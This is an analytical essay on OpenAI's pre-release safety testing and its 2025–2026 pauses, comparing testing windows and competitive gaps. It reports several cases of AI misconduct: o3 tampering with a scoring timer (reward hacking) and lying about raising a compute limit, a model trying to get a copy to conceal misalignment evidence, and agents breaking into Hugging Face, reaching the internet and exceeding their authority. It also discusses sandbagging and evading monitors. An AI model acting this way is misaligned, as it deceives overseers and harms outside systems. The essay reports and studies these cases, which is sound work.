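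OpenAI released o3 under a revised framework, and the system card lists custom post-training among the methods OpenAI used, with helpful-only versions as an example. These versions answer part of the complaint, because testers could see what the model knew even where it would normally refuse, but training a model not to refuse doesn't teach it any more virology. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued for stronger tests in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. A commenter there pointed out that the most capable version doesn't exist yet when a model is released, because people keep improving the scaffolds around it. Adler agreed that scaffolds matter, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

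### How long did outside testers have?

METR had more time with o3 than Criddle's "just days" suggests. OpenAI gives 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, while METR's report, as miclchen quotes it, gives three weeks. The figures would match if OpenAI counted working days. Neither figure contradicts the Financial Times, whose sources said only that some testers had less than a week.

Labs rarely publish these dates. miclchen collected the available ones with an AI model's help and checked some of them by hand. METR confirms two of the most useful figures. It received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5, a large model without the o-series' reasoning training, a week before its release in February 2025, and had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. The later entries include METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming, and METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol, the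 flagship model OpenAI introduced in June 2026. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of the full o1 but called its findings preliminary (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Empty cells in the table mean the dates or details aren't public.

| Model | Outside testers | Time before release | Version tested | Limits the testers stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
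| GPT-4, March 2023 | Red teamers and others | Six months, according to the Financial Times | Early versions | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red teamers | About ten weeks | Successive checkpoints | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | METR | None; it tested after the launch | | |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | Six days of testing | | No confident upper bound on ability |
| o1, December 2024 | METR | | Earlier checkpoint | |
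| o1, December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | | | Preliminary and partial findings |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Seven days | Earlier checkpoint | |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Earlier checkpoints | Short evaluation, simple scaffolds |
| o3, April 2025 | Some testers, unnamed | Less than a week | | |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access for four | Early checkpoints | No assessment of alignment or misuse |
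| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | | Relied partly on OpenAI's assertions |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days | Two pre-release checkpoints | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Some questions require deeper access to OpenAI's systems |

The six months for GPT-4 and the six days for o1-preview aren't quite comparable. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but miclchen found no statement of how long each expert could use the model. A tester who joined late would have had much less than six months. METR's figures are the best guide to what changed between launches because they come from one organisation doing broadly similar work each time.

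### Did the windows keep shrinking?

METR had six days to test o1-preview, seven for GPT-4.5, 15 days or three weeks for o3, and three weeks for GPT-5. Its testing windows lengthened over the year in which newspapers reported that OpenAI was sharply cutting testing time. If testing time fell as steeply as the Financial Times' sources say, it did so before o1-preview. METR's figures are consistent with other testers having had less than a week with o3, but they rule out the claim that every launch was more rushed than the one before.

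The evidence since GPT-5 is mixed. METR's window for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a week shorter, though that model was a specialised version of one OpenAI had already released. SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology, had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no METR report on an OpenAI model between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

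OpenAI doesn't say how long it tested GPT-5.6, but it says it put the models and safeguards through its "most extensive evaluation period yet" before making them generally available. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released the models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The evaluation period may include some of that preview, in which case it wouldn't be comparable with METR's earlier testing windows.

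But some testers told Axios that July that they were getting far less time before releases than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Two weeks of access under those conditions might allow less testing than one week without them. The testers didn't say which companies they meant, so OpenAI's claim and theirs could both be true.

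The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. Of METR's dated access periods in the table, only the one for GPT-5 was that long. It ran from 10 July to the release on 7 August, and METR spent only three of those four weeks testing. On the day OpenAI released o3, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for all frontier models, arguing that "safety shouldn’t put you behind". If every lab had to observe the minimum, none could gain a lead by testing for less time.

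Testers of other companies' models have had similarly little time. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The UK's institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to miclchen. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Short testing periods at several labs fit the close-race hypothesis if those labs were nearly level, but the industry may also have simply come to treat a week or two as normal. The dates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

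### Which tests can OpenAI automate?

In response to the Financial Times, OpenAI said its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Automated tests can try far more in a week than any tester working by hand. A computer can send thousands of forbidden requests to a model, have another model grade the replies, and run hacking challenges day and night. OpenAI gave o3 more than 100 hacking challenges and ran each one 16 times. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o3 solved 89% of the high-school ones, 68% of the college ones and 59% of the professional ones. GPT-4o had solved almost none above high-school level, though on a different set and with ten attempts at each.

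Even tests that require experts need their help mostly in advance. OpenAI wrote its questions on biological threats with Gryphon Scientific, a company experienced with dangerous biological agents. A version of o1-preview graded the answers, after OpenAI checked the model's grading against an expert's. For a test on fixing laboratory procedures, 19 scientists with doctorates provided the baseline scores. OpenAI can then run the same tests on the next model without asking the experts again, so a shorter testing window doesn't necessarily mean less testing.

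But the automated tests don't measure everything that the slower ones did. OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-4o had included a trial with real experts and novices. The four biology tests it lists for o3 put their questions to the model alone. They can reveal what a model knows, but not how much a beginner could do with it. OpenAI wrote that several of its tests showed its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would have meant a High rating. A trial with real novices would have been especially useful just then. (City AM went too far the other way when it reported that, according to some researchers, OpenAI no longer rigorously tested for such risks.)

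A lab that relies on automatic scores can also mistake cheating for skill, as METR's tests of o3 showed. In one task, the model had to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the program that scored it, for instance by changing the timer so that the calculation seemed to take almost no time. o3 tried this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, in roughly 1% of all METR's task attempts, and METR scored the successful hacks as zero.

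Apollo Research's tests also require careful reading of what the model does. In one test, Apollo gave o3 100 credits of computing time, too few for an urgent job, and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 credits. When a system administrator asked about the limit later, the model falsely claimed to have stayed within the original amount. A program can check whether the limit changed, but judging whether a model's explanation is a lie or an honest mistake takes more thought. Another model can do some of that reading, but someone then has to check its judgments.

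Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article, quotes Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, who said that making such systems safe can take significant time and experts from dozens of disciplines. He added that outside access mattered even more than extra time, because a company's own testers can't cover all the languages and uses of its products.

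OpenAI's reply also doesn't address the outside testers. Automation inside the company could explain why its own teams finished sooner, but it doesn't speed up METR or a government institute, which have to adapt their own tasks and scaffolds to each model. If OpenAI's tests had become so much faster, it could have given outside testers the days it saved.

### What METR couldn't establish about o3

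METR estimated that o3 could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half. This was a higher result than for any other public model it had tested, and higher than it had forecast from earlier trends. METR didn't think the results indicated a significant catastrophic risk. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* reports that METR tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple scaffolds only, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores. So an hour and a half was closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. OpenAI also describes the results of its own o3 tests as a lower bound on what the model could do.

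More time would have helped with that problem, but it couldn't have ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in tests to hide its abilities. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but a model that sandbagged carefully wouldn't leave one there. To detect it reliably, METR would probably have had to analyse the model's internal reasoning. METR also thought that tests on a fully trained model can support only limited safety assurances, and that testing during development might matter more.

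A few months later, OpenAI gave METR much more information for its evaluation of GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning and caught many cases of cheating, and its review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be holding back. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about matters METR couldn't examine itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls the evaluation "a big step forward". METR used similar evidence for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it may have learned more about that model in two weeks than it had about o3 in a longer evaluation.

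The checklist's obvious drawback is that METR has to trust the answers. METR relied, for example, on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique it knew of that would greatly improve the model's performance. If that were false, METR's estimate could be far too low and its staff might never find out.

By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model's awareness of being tested had become a bigger obstacle to testing than lack of time. METR saw the model reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported that it had once tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR worried that further training might only teach models to evade monitoring better. METR (2026) considers this "impossible to validate" with traditional pre-release tests, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

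METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR defends such agreements because they let companies share technical details they would otherwise withhold. Lawrence Chan, a former METR employee, told Axios that testers depend on companies' goodwill and "have to stay on their good side". He thought this dependence led to short testing windows and limited access. METR did publish its remark about how little time it had with o3, so testers can complain at least mildly. But some of the harsher complaints about that launch were anonymous.

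## What did OpenAI do once rivals had caught up, from late 2025 through 2026?

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which soon led most of the rankings on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from rival chatbots. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Google had declared its own "code red" over ChatGPT three years earlier (Fortune, 2025).

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the code red. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed it through its own anonymous sources, and OpenAI executives later discussed it openly with reporters. Altman called for a "surge" of work to improve ChatGPT and asked staff to put off other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising.

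### Did the code red bring GPT-5.2 forward?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*, anonymous sources told The Verge that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December but moved it up to the 9th.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, denied that the code red had set the release date. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, quotes her as saying that it helped with the release, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI also said that some business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so a version of it must have existed before the memo. But the model could have been in the works for months, as Simo said, and still have come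 out earlier than planned, because a company can bring a launch forward only if the model is nearly ready.

Some employees reportedly asked for GPT-5.2 to be released later so that there would be more time to improve it, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Those improvements may or may not have involved safety. The complaint is much weaker than the plea for more safety testing that Fortune reported from the days before GPT-4o's launch.

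Outsiders know little about how OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 for dangerous abilities. Customers with early access, including Zoom and the legal software company Harvey, helped test its performance. METR lists no report on GPT-5.2. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols, but the improvements she mentioned concerned self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, not catastrophic risks.

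The events of December 2025 are therefore fair evidence that a rival's success can hurry a launch, but hardly any evidence that it made OpenAI test less. They also do little to distinguish the close-race hypothesis from the lagging hypothesis, because OpenAI was then both close to the leader and behind it.

### Warnings from inside the company

Clearer evidence of haste comes from the following year. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published on 29 September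 2026. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

The reporters saw messages from the exchange, so this account is firmer than the anonymous recollections behind most stories about GPT-4o. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them and had slowed some development. In the remarks that the paper printed, he didn't deny the exchange. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.)

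OpenAI had already nearly conceded the employees' main point. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on frontier training runs. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

It is less clear that OpenAI cut corners by its own earlier standards. It may have monitored its tests as much as it always had, while the models became able to do damage during a test. The dispute over GPT-4o was about whether testers had enough time to find dangers before the release, but by 2026 rushed testing could itself cause harm before anything was released.

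The executives put the launch date ahead of what worried staff were asking for, as Murati reportedly did in 2024. But the article doesn't name the models or connect their release dates to a rival. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, an AI security firm, told the paper that OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". This was an outsider's impression, and he also mentioned how fast the company had grown.

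Other parts of the article suggest a broader neglect of security. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group's bug report made no progress until one of the group's analysts contacted friends at OpenAI. Fixing a reported bug seldom delays a model, so weak management explains these lapses at least as well as competition does.

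Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who had described the Indian trial of GPT-4, said the incidents were "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, though he thought other companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. If OpenAI's security was worse than theirs, the close race can't fully explain why, because all four companies were in it.

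### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI also slowed down several times in 2026, and nearly everything outsiders know about these decisions comes from the company itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the first pause, and the company's statement of 18 August describes the next few. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of the September pause, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

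In the table, RL means reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts a task many times and gets rewards for good attempts. Astra is OpenAI's line of largest models, and Sol and Luna are cheaper ones.

| Start, 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or withheld | Trigger | Length | What went on meanwhile | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some weeks before 20 July | Internal use of a long-running model | Unwanted actions during that use | Not public | Work on new tests and monitoring | OpenAI |
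| July | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The break-in | Varied from project to project | Some runs resumed under tighter controls | OpenAI |
| 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Much of it still paused on 18 August | Astra work that met the rules | OpenAI; a White House official confirmed the delay |
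| By 18 August | RL training of the latest models meant for release | The break-in and the signs about Astra | Two weeks | Other research | OpenAI |
| By 18 August | The largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | OpenAI |
| 20 September | Training of the most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Launches of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI |
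| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authority | Scrapped; GPT-6.2 Astra followed after 50 days | Launch of GPT-6.1 Sol the next day | OpenAI |

The first pause came before OpenAI knew of the break-in. Employees were using a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it did things that OpenAI's usual tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests based on those failures and then restored limited access. On 20 July it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* says that OpenAI shut down a service used for training that same day, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's report covered only the one model, but the timing suggests that its monitoring was missing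 a good deal elsewhere.

OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of why it paused in August. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But its written statement from the same day lists the break-in as one of two developments behind the slowdown, and in September OpenAI wrote that it had paused RL training after the incident. The written versions are easier to believe because the measures followed the break-in so closely.

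The other development concerned Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also describes the slowdown as required by the framework. So OpenAI followed its own rule even though this was a burden. It estimated that the new monitoring took about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI has reasons to stress its sacrifices, though news of delays would also please its competitors.

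When OpenAI announced its two-week pause in RL training, it described the pause in the past tense. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September statement *Path to Astra*.

### GPT-6 Astra and the September pause

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after slowing work on it. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical in cybersecurity (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. The public version refused advanced hacking requests.

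Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 two days earlier, on 1 September. The timing recalls GPT-4o's launch on the eve of Google's conference, but the evidence here is much weaker, since it consists only of the close dates. Such coincidences are common when labs release so many models. OpenAI alone launched models on 3, 22 and 29 September.

On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). NPR connects the pause with another disclosure, that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions and visited government websites, but in October OpenAI attributed the pause to the research model's internet access.

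To check its repairs, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape. The agents found new flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

OpenAI alone would judge whether it was confident enough to resume. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a harder route.

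The pause applied to training but not to sales. According to its published list of releases, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. It had presumably trained these models before 20 September, so launching them didn't break the pause. Because OpenAI could still launch new models, the pause probably cost it little revenue in the short run.

### The withheld model

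On 28 September OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what kind of work it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models. Jain said a model is more useful if it keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but OpenAI also has to stop it from doing things nobody authorised.

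Of OpenAI's decisions in 2026, this one looks most like restraint. The company gave up a planned launch because its own researchers had raised concerns about the model. In 2024, it had reportedly refused even to delay a launch.

OpenAI had commercial reasons too. A business doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then describes its work badly. OpenAI also had other models to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was already out and the company advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as offering "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. In effect, OpenAI had a fallback, as it had planned for GPT-4o, which made it easier to listen to its researchers.

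OpenAI released its next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) points out that Anthropic's stock market debut was days away. OpenAI had put off its own listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. None of this proves that investors or Anthropic influenced the date, but OpenAI had plenty of reason to fill the gap in its model range soon.

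OpenAI released the new model to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers on the first day, as Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports, and also to developers. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity, and High in its ability to speed up AI development, a first for one of its public models. The company had also extended its monitoring and tightened its filters against dangerous requests.

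So in less than eleven weeks, OpenAI had gone from a staged release of its first Critical model to a same-day release of another. Better safeguards could justify that change. OpenAI was also still restricting some releases. On 5 November it had released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

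### What had changed?

The race was no less close than before. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, it scored three points below Anthropic's best model and two above Google's on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. If a close race were enough to make a lab hurry, OpenAI should have been as reluctant to stop in 2026 as it was in 2024.

The most obvious difference is the harm. Before the break-in, two employees warned that monitoring was inadequate, and executives told them the tests had to stay on schedule. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped much of the same kind of work. These two responses came only months apart, from the same company with the same competitors, so they make a better comparison than GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models had also become more dangerous in the meantime.

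As that danger grew, OpenAI's own rules required it to stop. The Preparedness Framework had not required this for GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated no higher than medium risk, but it did for Astra because of the model's possible Critical rating. A lab that rates its own models can rate them too low, but OpenAI announced Astra's possible rating while still uncertain, knowing the announcement would mean a delay.

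The Trump administration had also intervened, asking OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. On 24 June, Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls the request the first of its kind to an American AI company. The request came from two offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, before the break-in.

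The government seems to have had less to do with the later pauses. A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans for Astra. By then, members of Congress were discussing new controls, including a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. But President Trump was dismissing calls for stronger guardrails in September, when OpenAI paused training again and withheld a model. OpenAI may still have been trying to prevent regulation, since a company that pauses voluntarily can argue that it doesn't need to be forced.

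Rivals made pledges to each other too late to explain OpenAI's pause in August. Anthropic maintained at the time that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Then on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

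The promise that Altman matched in this exchange concerned access for evaluators. It did not oblige either company to stop training or delay a model, so OpenAI had no assurance that Anthropic would wait. The exchange might still have made the September decisions easier, because a lab loses less by stopping if it expects its rival to be careful too, but the September pause also had its own obvious trigger.

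Lawsuits can explain even less of the timing. OpenAI already faced several over users' deaths when it launched GPT-5.2, and someone filed another on the day of the launch. It faced many more by late 2026, but the main change was probably in who might sue. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them that suffered a loss could blame OpenAI without arguing about how a user had behaved.

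### Does a forced pause count as restraint?

A sceptic can reply that OpenAI was only repairing a system that had failed, and that stopping to fix a failure doesn't show restraint. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping", and that the companies had settled on the milder word "pacing".

The reply fits the July shutdown very well and the September pause fairly well. It fits the Astra slowdown less well, because Astra hadn't been involved in the break-in and OpenAI acted on test results. But OpenAI made that decision within weeks of the break-in, when ignoring such results would have looked terrible. GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case for the sceptic to explain, though it too came a week after an incident. There is no example from 2026 of OpenAI stopping a large training run when nothing had recently gone wrong.

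The pauses were also short. OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in September, and it kept launching products. A lab hurried by a close race might pause for as little time as it could defend, but the lengths don't show whether OpenAI did, because nobody knows how long a lab with a comfortable lead would have stopped after the same incidents.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace". In the same essay, he wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. Kahn called this argument circular, since it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. A company that accepted both of Pachocki's points could justify either pausing or speeding up, depending on which danger seemed more urgent.

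In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Axios asked in August whether the labs' financial ambitions would override their safety concerns, and noted that in February Anthropic had softened its own promise to pause. OpenAI's ambitions evidently did not prevent it from pausing, but the pauses may have set it back less than its managers would once have feared. After two interruptions to training and a scrapped flagship, it was still within a few points of the lead in November. If a few weeks rarely change who is ahead, a lab in a close race gives up less by testing properly than the close-race hypothesis assumes. But OpenAI may instead have kept its place because its rivals had also slowed down.

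## Where did OpenAI stand at each launch, and what else was pressing on it?

Reporters mostly treated OpenAI as the leader of the race, and it usually was. But just before it released o1-preview, o3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model trailed a rival's, according to scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Just before GPT-4o, OpenAI's best public model scored higher than its rivals' models, but the gap was too small to be sure it was ahead.

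### How Epoch compares models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. Labs don't all report the same benchmarks, so comparing simple averages would be unfair. Epoch uses a method from educational testing, which compares students who sat different exams. It estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

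1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty. For models near that difficulty, a lead of 0.7 ECI points adds about one percentage point on WeirdML and four on ARC-AGI. A lead of 2.9 points adds about six percentage points on WeirdML and fifteen on ARC-AGI.

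Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so OpenAI could not have seen these scores before launching GPT-4o, o1-preview or o3. They are a later estimate of where the companies stood, and managers may have judged that differently at the time.

### The gaps

The "before" column shows the score of OpenAI's best public model minus the best rival's score just before the launch. The "after" column makes the same comparison using the newly launched model. A plus sign means OpenAI was ahead.

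| Launch | Gap before | Gap after | Rival event nearby | Funding | Reported testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | +0.7 | +1.9 | Google's conference, the next day | No round reported | About a week for the final tests |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | −0.9 | +5.9 | None reported | Round of up to $7 billion under way | Six days for METR |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | −2.2 | +2.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 days earlier | Round of $40 billion announced 16 days earlier | 15 days or three weeks for METR; less than a week for some others |
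| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | −2.9 | +0.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 23 days earlier | Unclear | Not public |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | −2 | +2 | Claude Fable 5.1, two days earlier | Raising money by November | Not public |

Before GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model was GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 127.6, and the best rival was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at 126.9. Four months later, OpenAI's improved GPT-4o scored 129.1, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130. Google led before the next two launches in the table, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.9 against 142.7 for o1, then with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.4 against 150.5 for GPT-5 Pro. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the Astra figures only as whole numbers, with Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

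Epoch AI re-estimates all its scores from time to time. A later edition changes the first four gaps by no more than 0.4 points and reverses none of them. But the smallest gap is uncertain. In that edition, the 90% interval is 123.0 to 128.8 for GPT-4 Turbo and 122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus, so we can't tell which company had the better model in May 2024.

We can be more confident that OpenAI was behind before o1-preview. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130, so it has no interval, and most of GPT-4o's interval, 124.1 to 130.7, lies below that score. There is still more than a 5% chance that GPT-4o was the better model. Google's two leads are more certain, because the intervals overlap only at their ends.

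Re-estimating can also change which model leads. In Epoch's first edition, GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and in the later edition it is 0.8 points behind. The 0.8-point gap may describe Astra's testing period better than the −2 in the table, because Fable 5.1 came out only two days before Astra, too late to have much influence on how long OpenAI tested Astra.

All five gaps are small compared with OpenAI's early lead. Google's PaLM 2, released two months after GPT-4, scored about 11 points below it, and no rival passed GPT-4 for 352 days. Epoch estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At those rates, OpenAI's lead before GPT-4o equalled about six weeks of progress, and Google's lead before GPT-5.2 about eleven weeks.

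From GPT-4's release until 9 June 2026, an OpenAI model held Epoch's top score on 1,014 of 1,183 days, or 86% of the time. Rivals led for four short periods, the longest of them 84 days. Three of those periods ended when OpenAI released o1-preview, o3 and GPT-5.2, though in the first case the model that took the top score was the smaller o1-mini, released with o1-preview. This timing doesn't show that OpenAI hurries when a rival overtakes it. A rival's lead lasts until someone launches a better model, and that was usually OpenAI, so some of its launches were bound to fall at those moments whether or not it hurried them.

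In the Financial Times' account of o3, Criddle named Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors putting pressure on OpenAI, but by these scores only Google had a better public model than OpenAI. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 and xAI's Grok 3 scored 139.1, both well below o1. DeepSeek's R1, at 139.7, was also behind o1.

### Ahead by which measure?

OpenAI's managers could compare rivals' products with their own unreleased models. In September 2024 they had o1-preview, which scored nearly six points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so OpenAI must have looked well ahead to them even though outsiders saw it as slightly behind. Anthropic and Google also had unreleased models, and OpenAI could only guess how good those were.

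The difference matters even more for o3. OpenAI had shown o3's results in December 2024, four months before releasing it, so it already had some version of the model that would retake the public lead when Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in March 2025. This makes the short testing window harder to excuse, because OpenAI could have given outside testers an early version months earlier. But the released version may have been quite different, and testers given an early one would have had the same complaint about checkpoints.

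If METR had three weeks with o3, it started around 26 March, the day after Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared. OpenAI is very unlikely to have arranged those tests in response to Google's model. It could have shortened them afterwards, but nobody has reported that it did.

OpenAI was ahead at all five launches if the model being launched is counted. That is partly to be expected, because a company has good reason to launch when it can claim the best model. At GPT-5.2's launch, the lead was only 0.3 points, or 1.3 points for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro.

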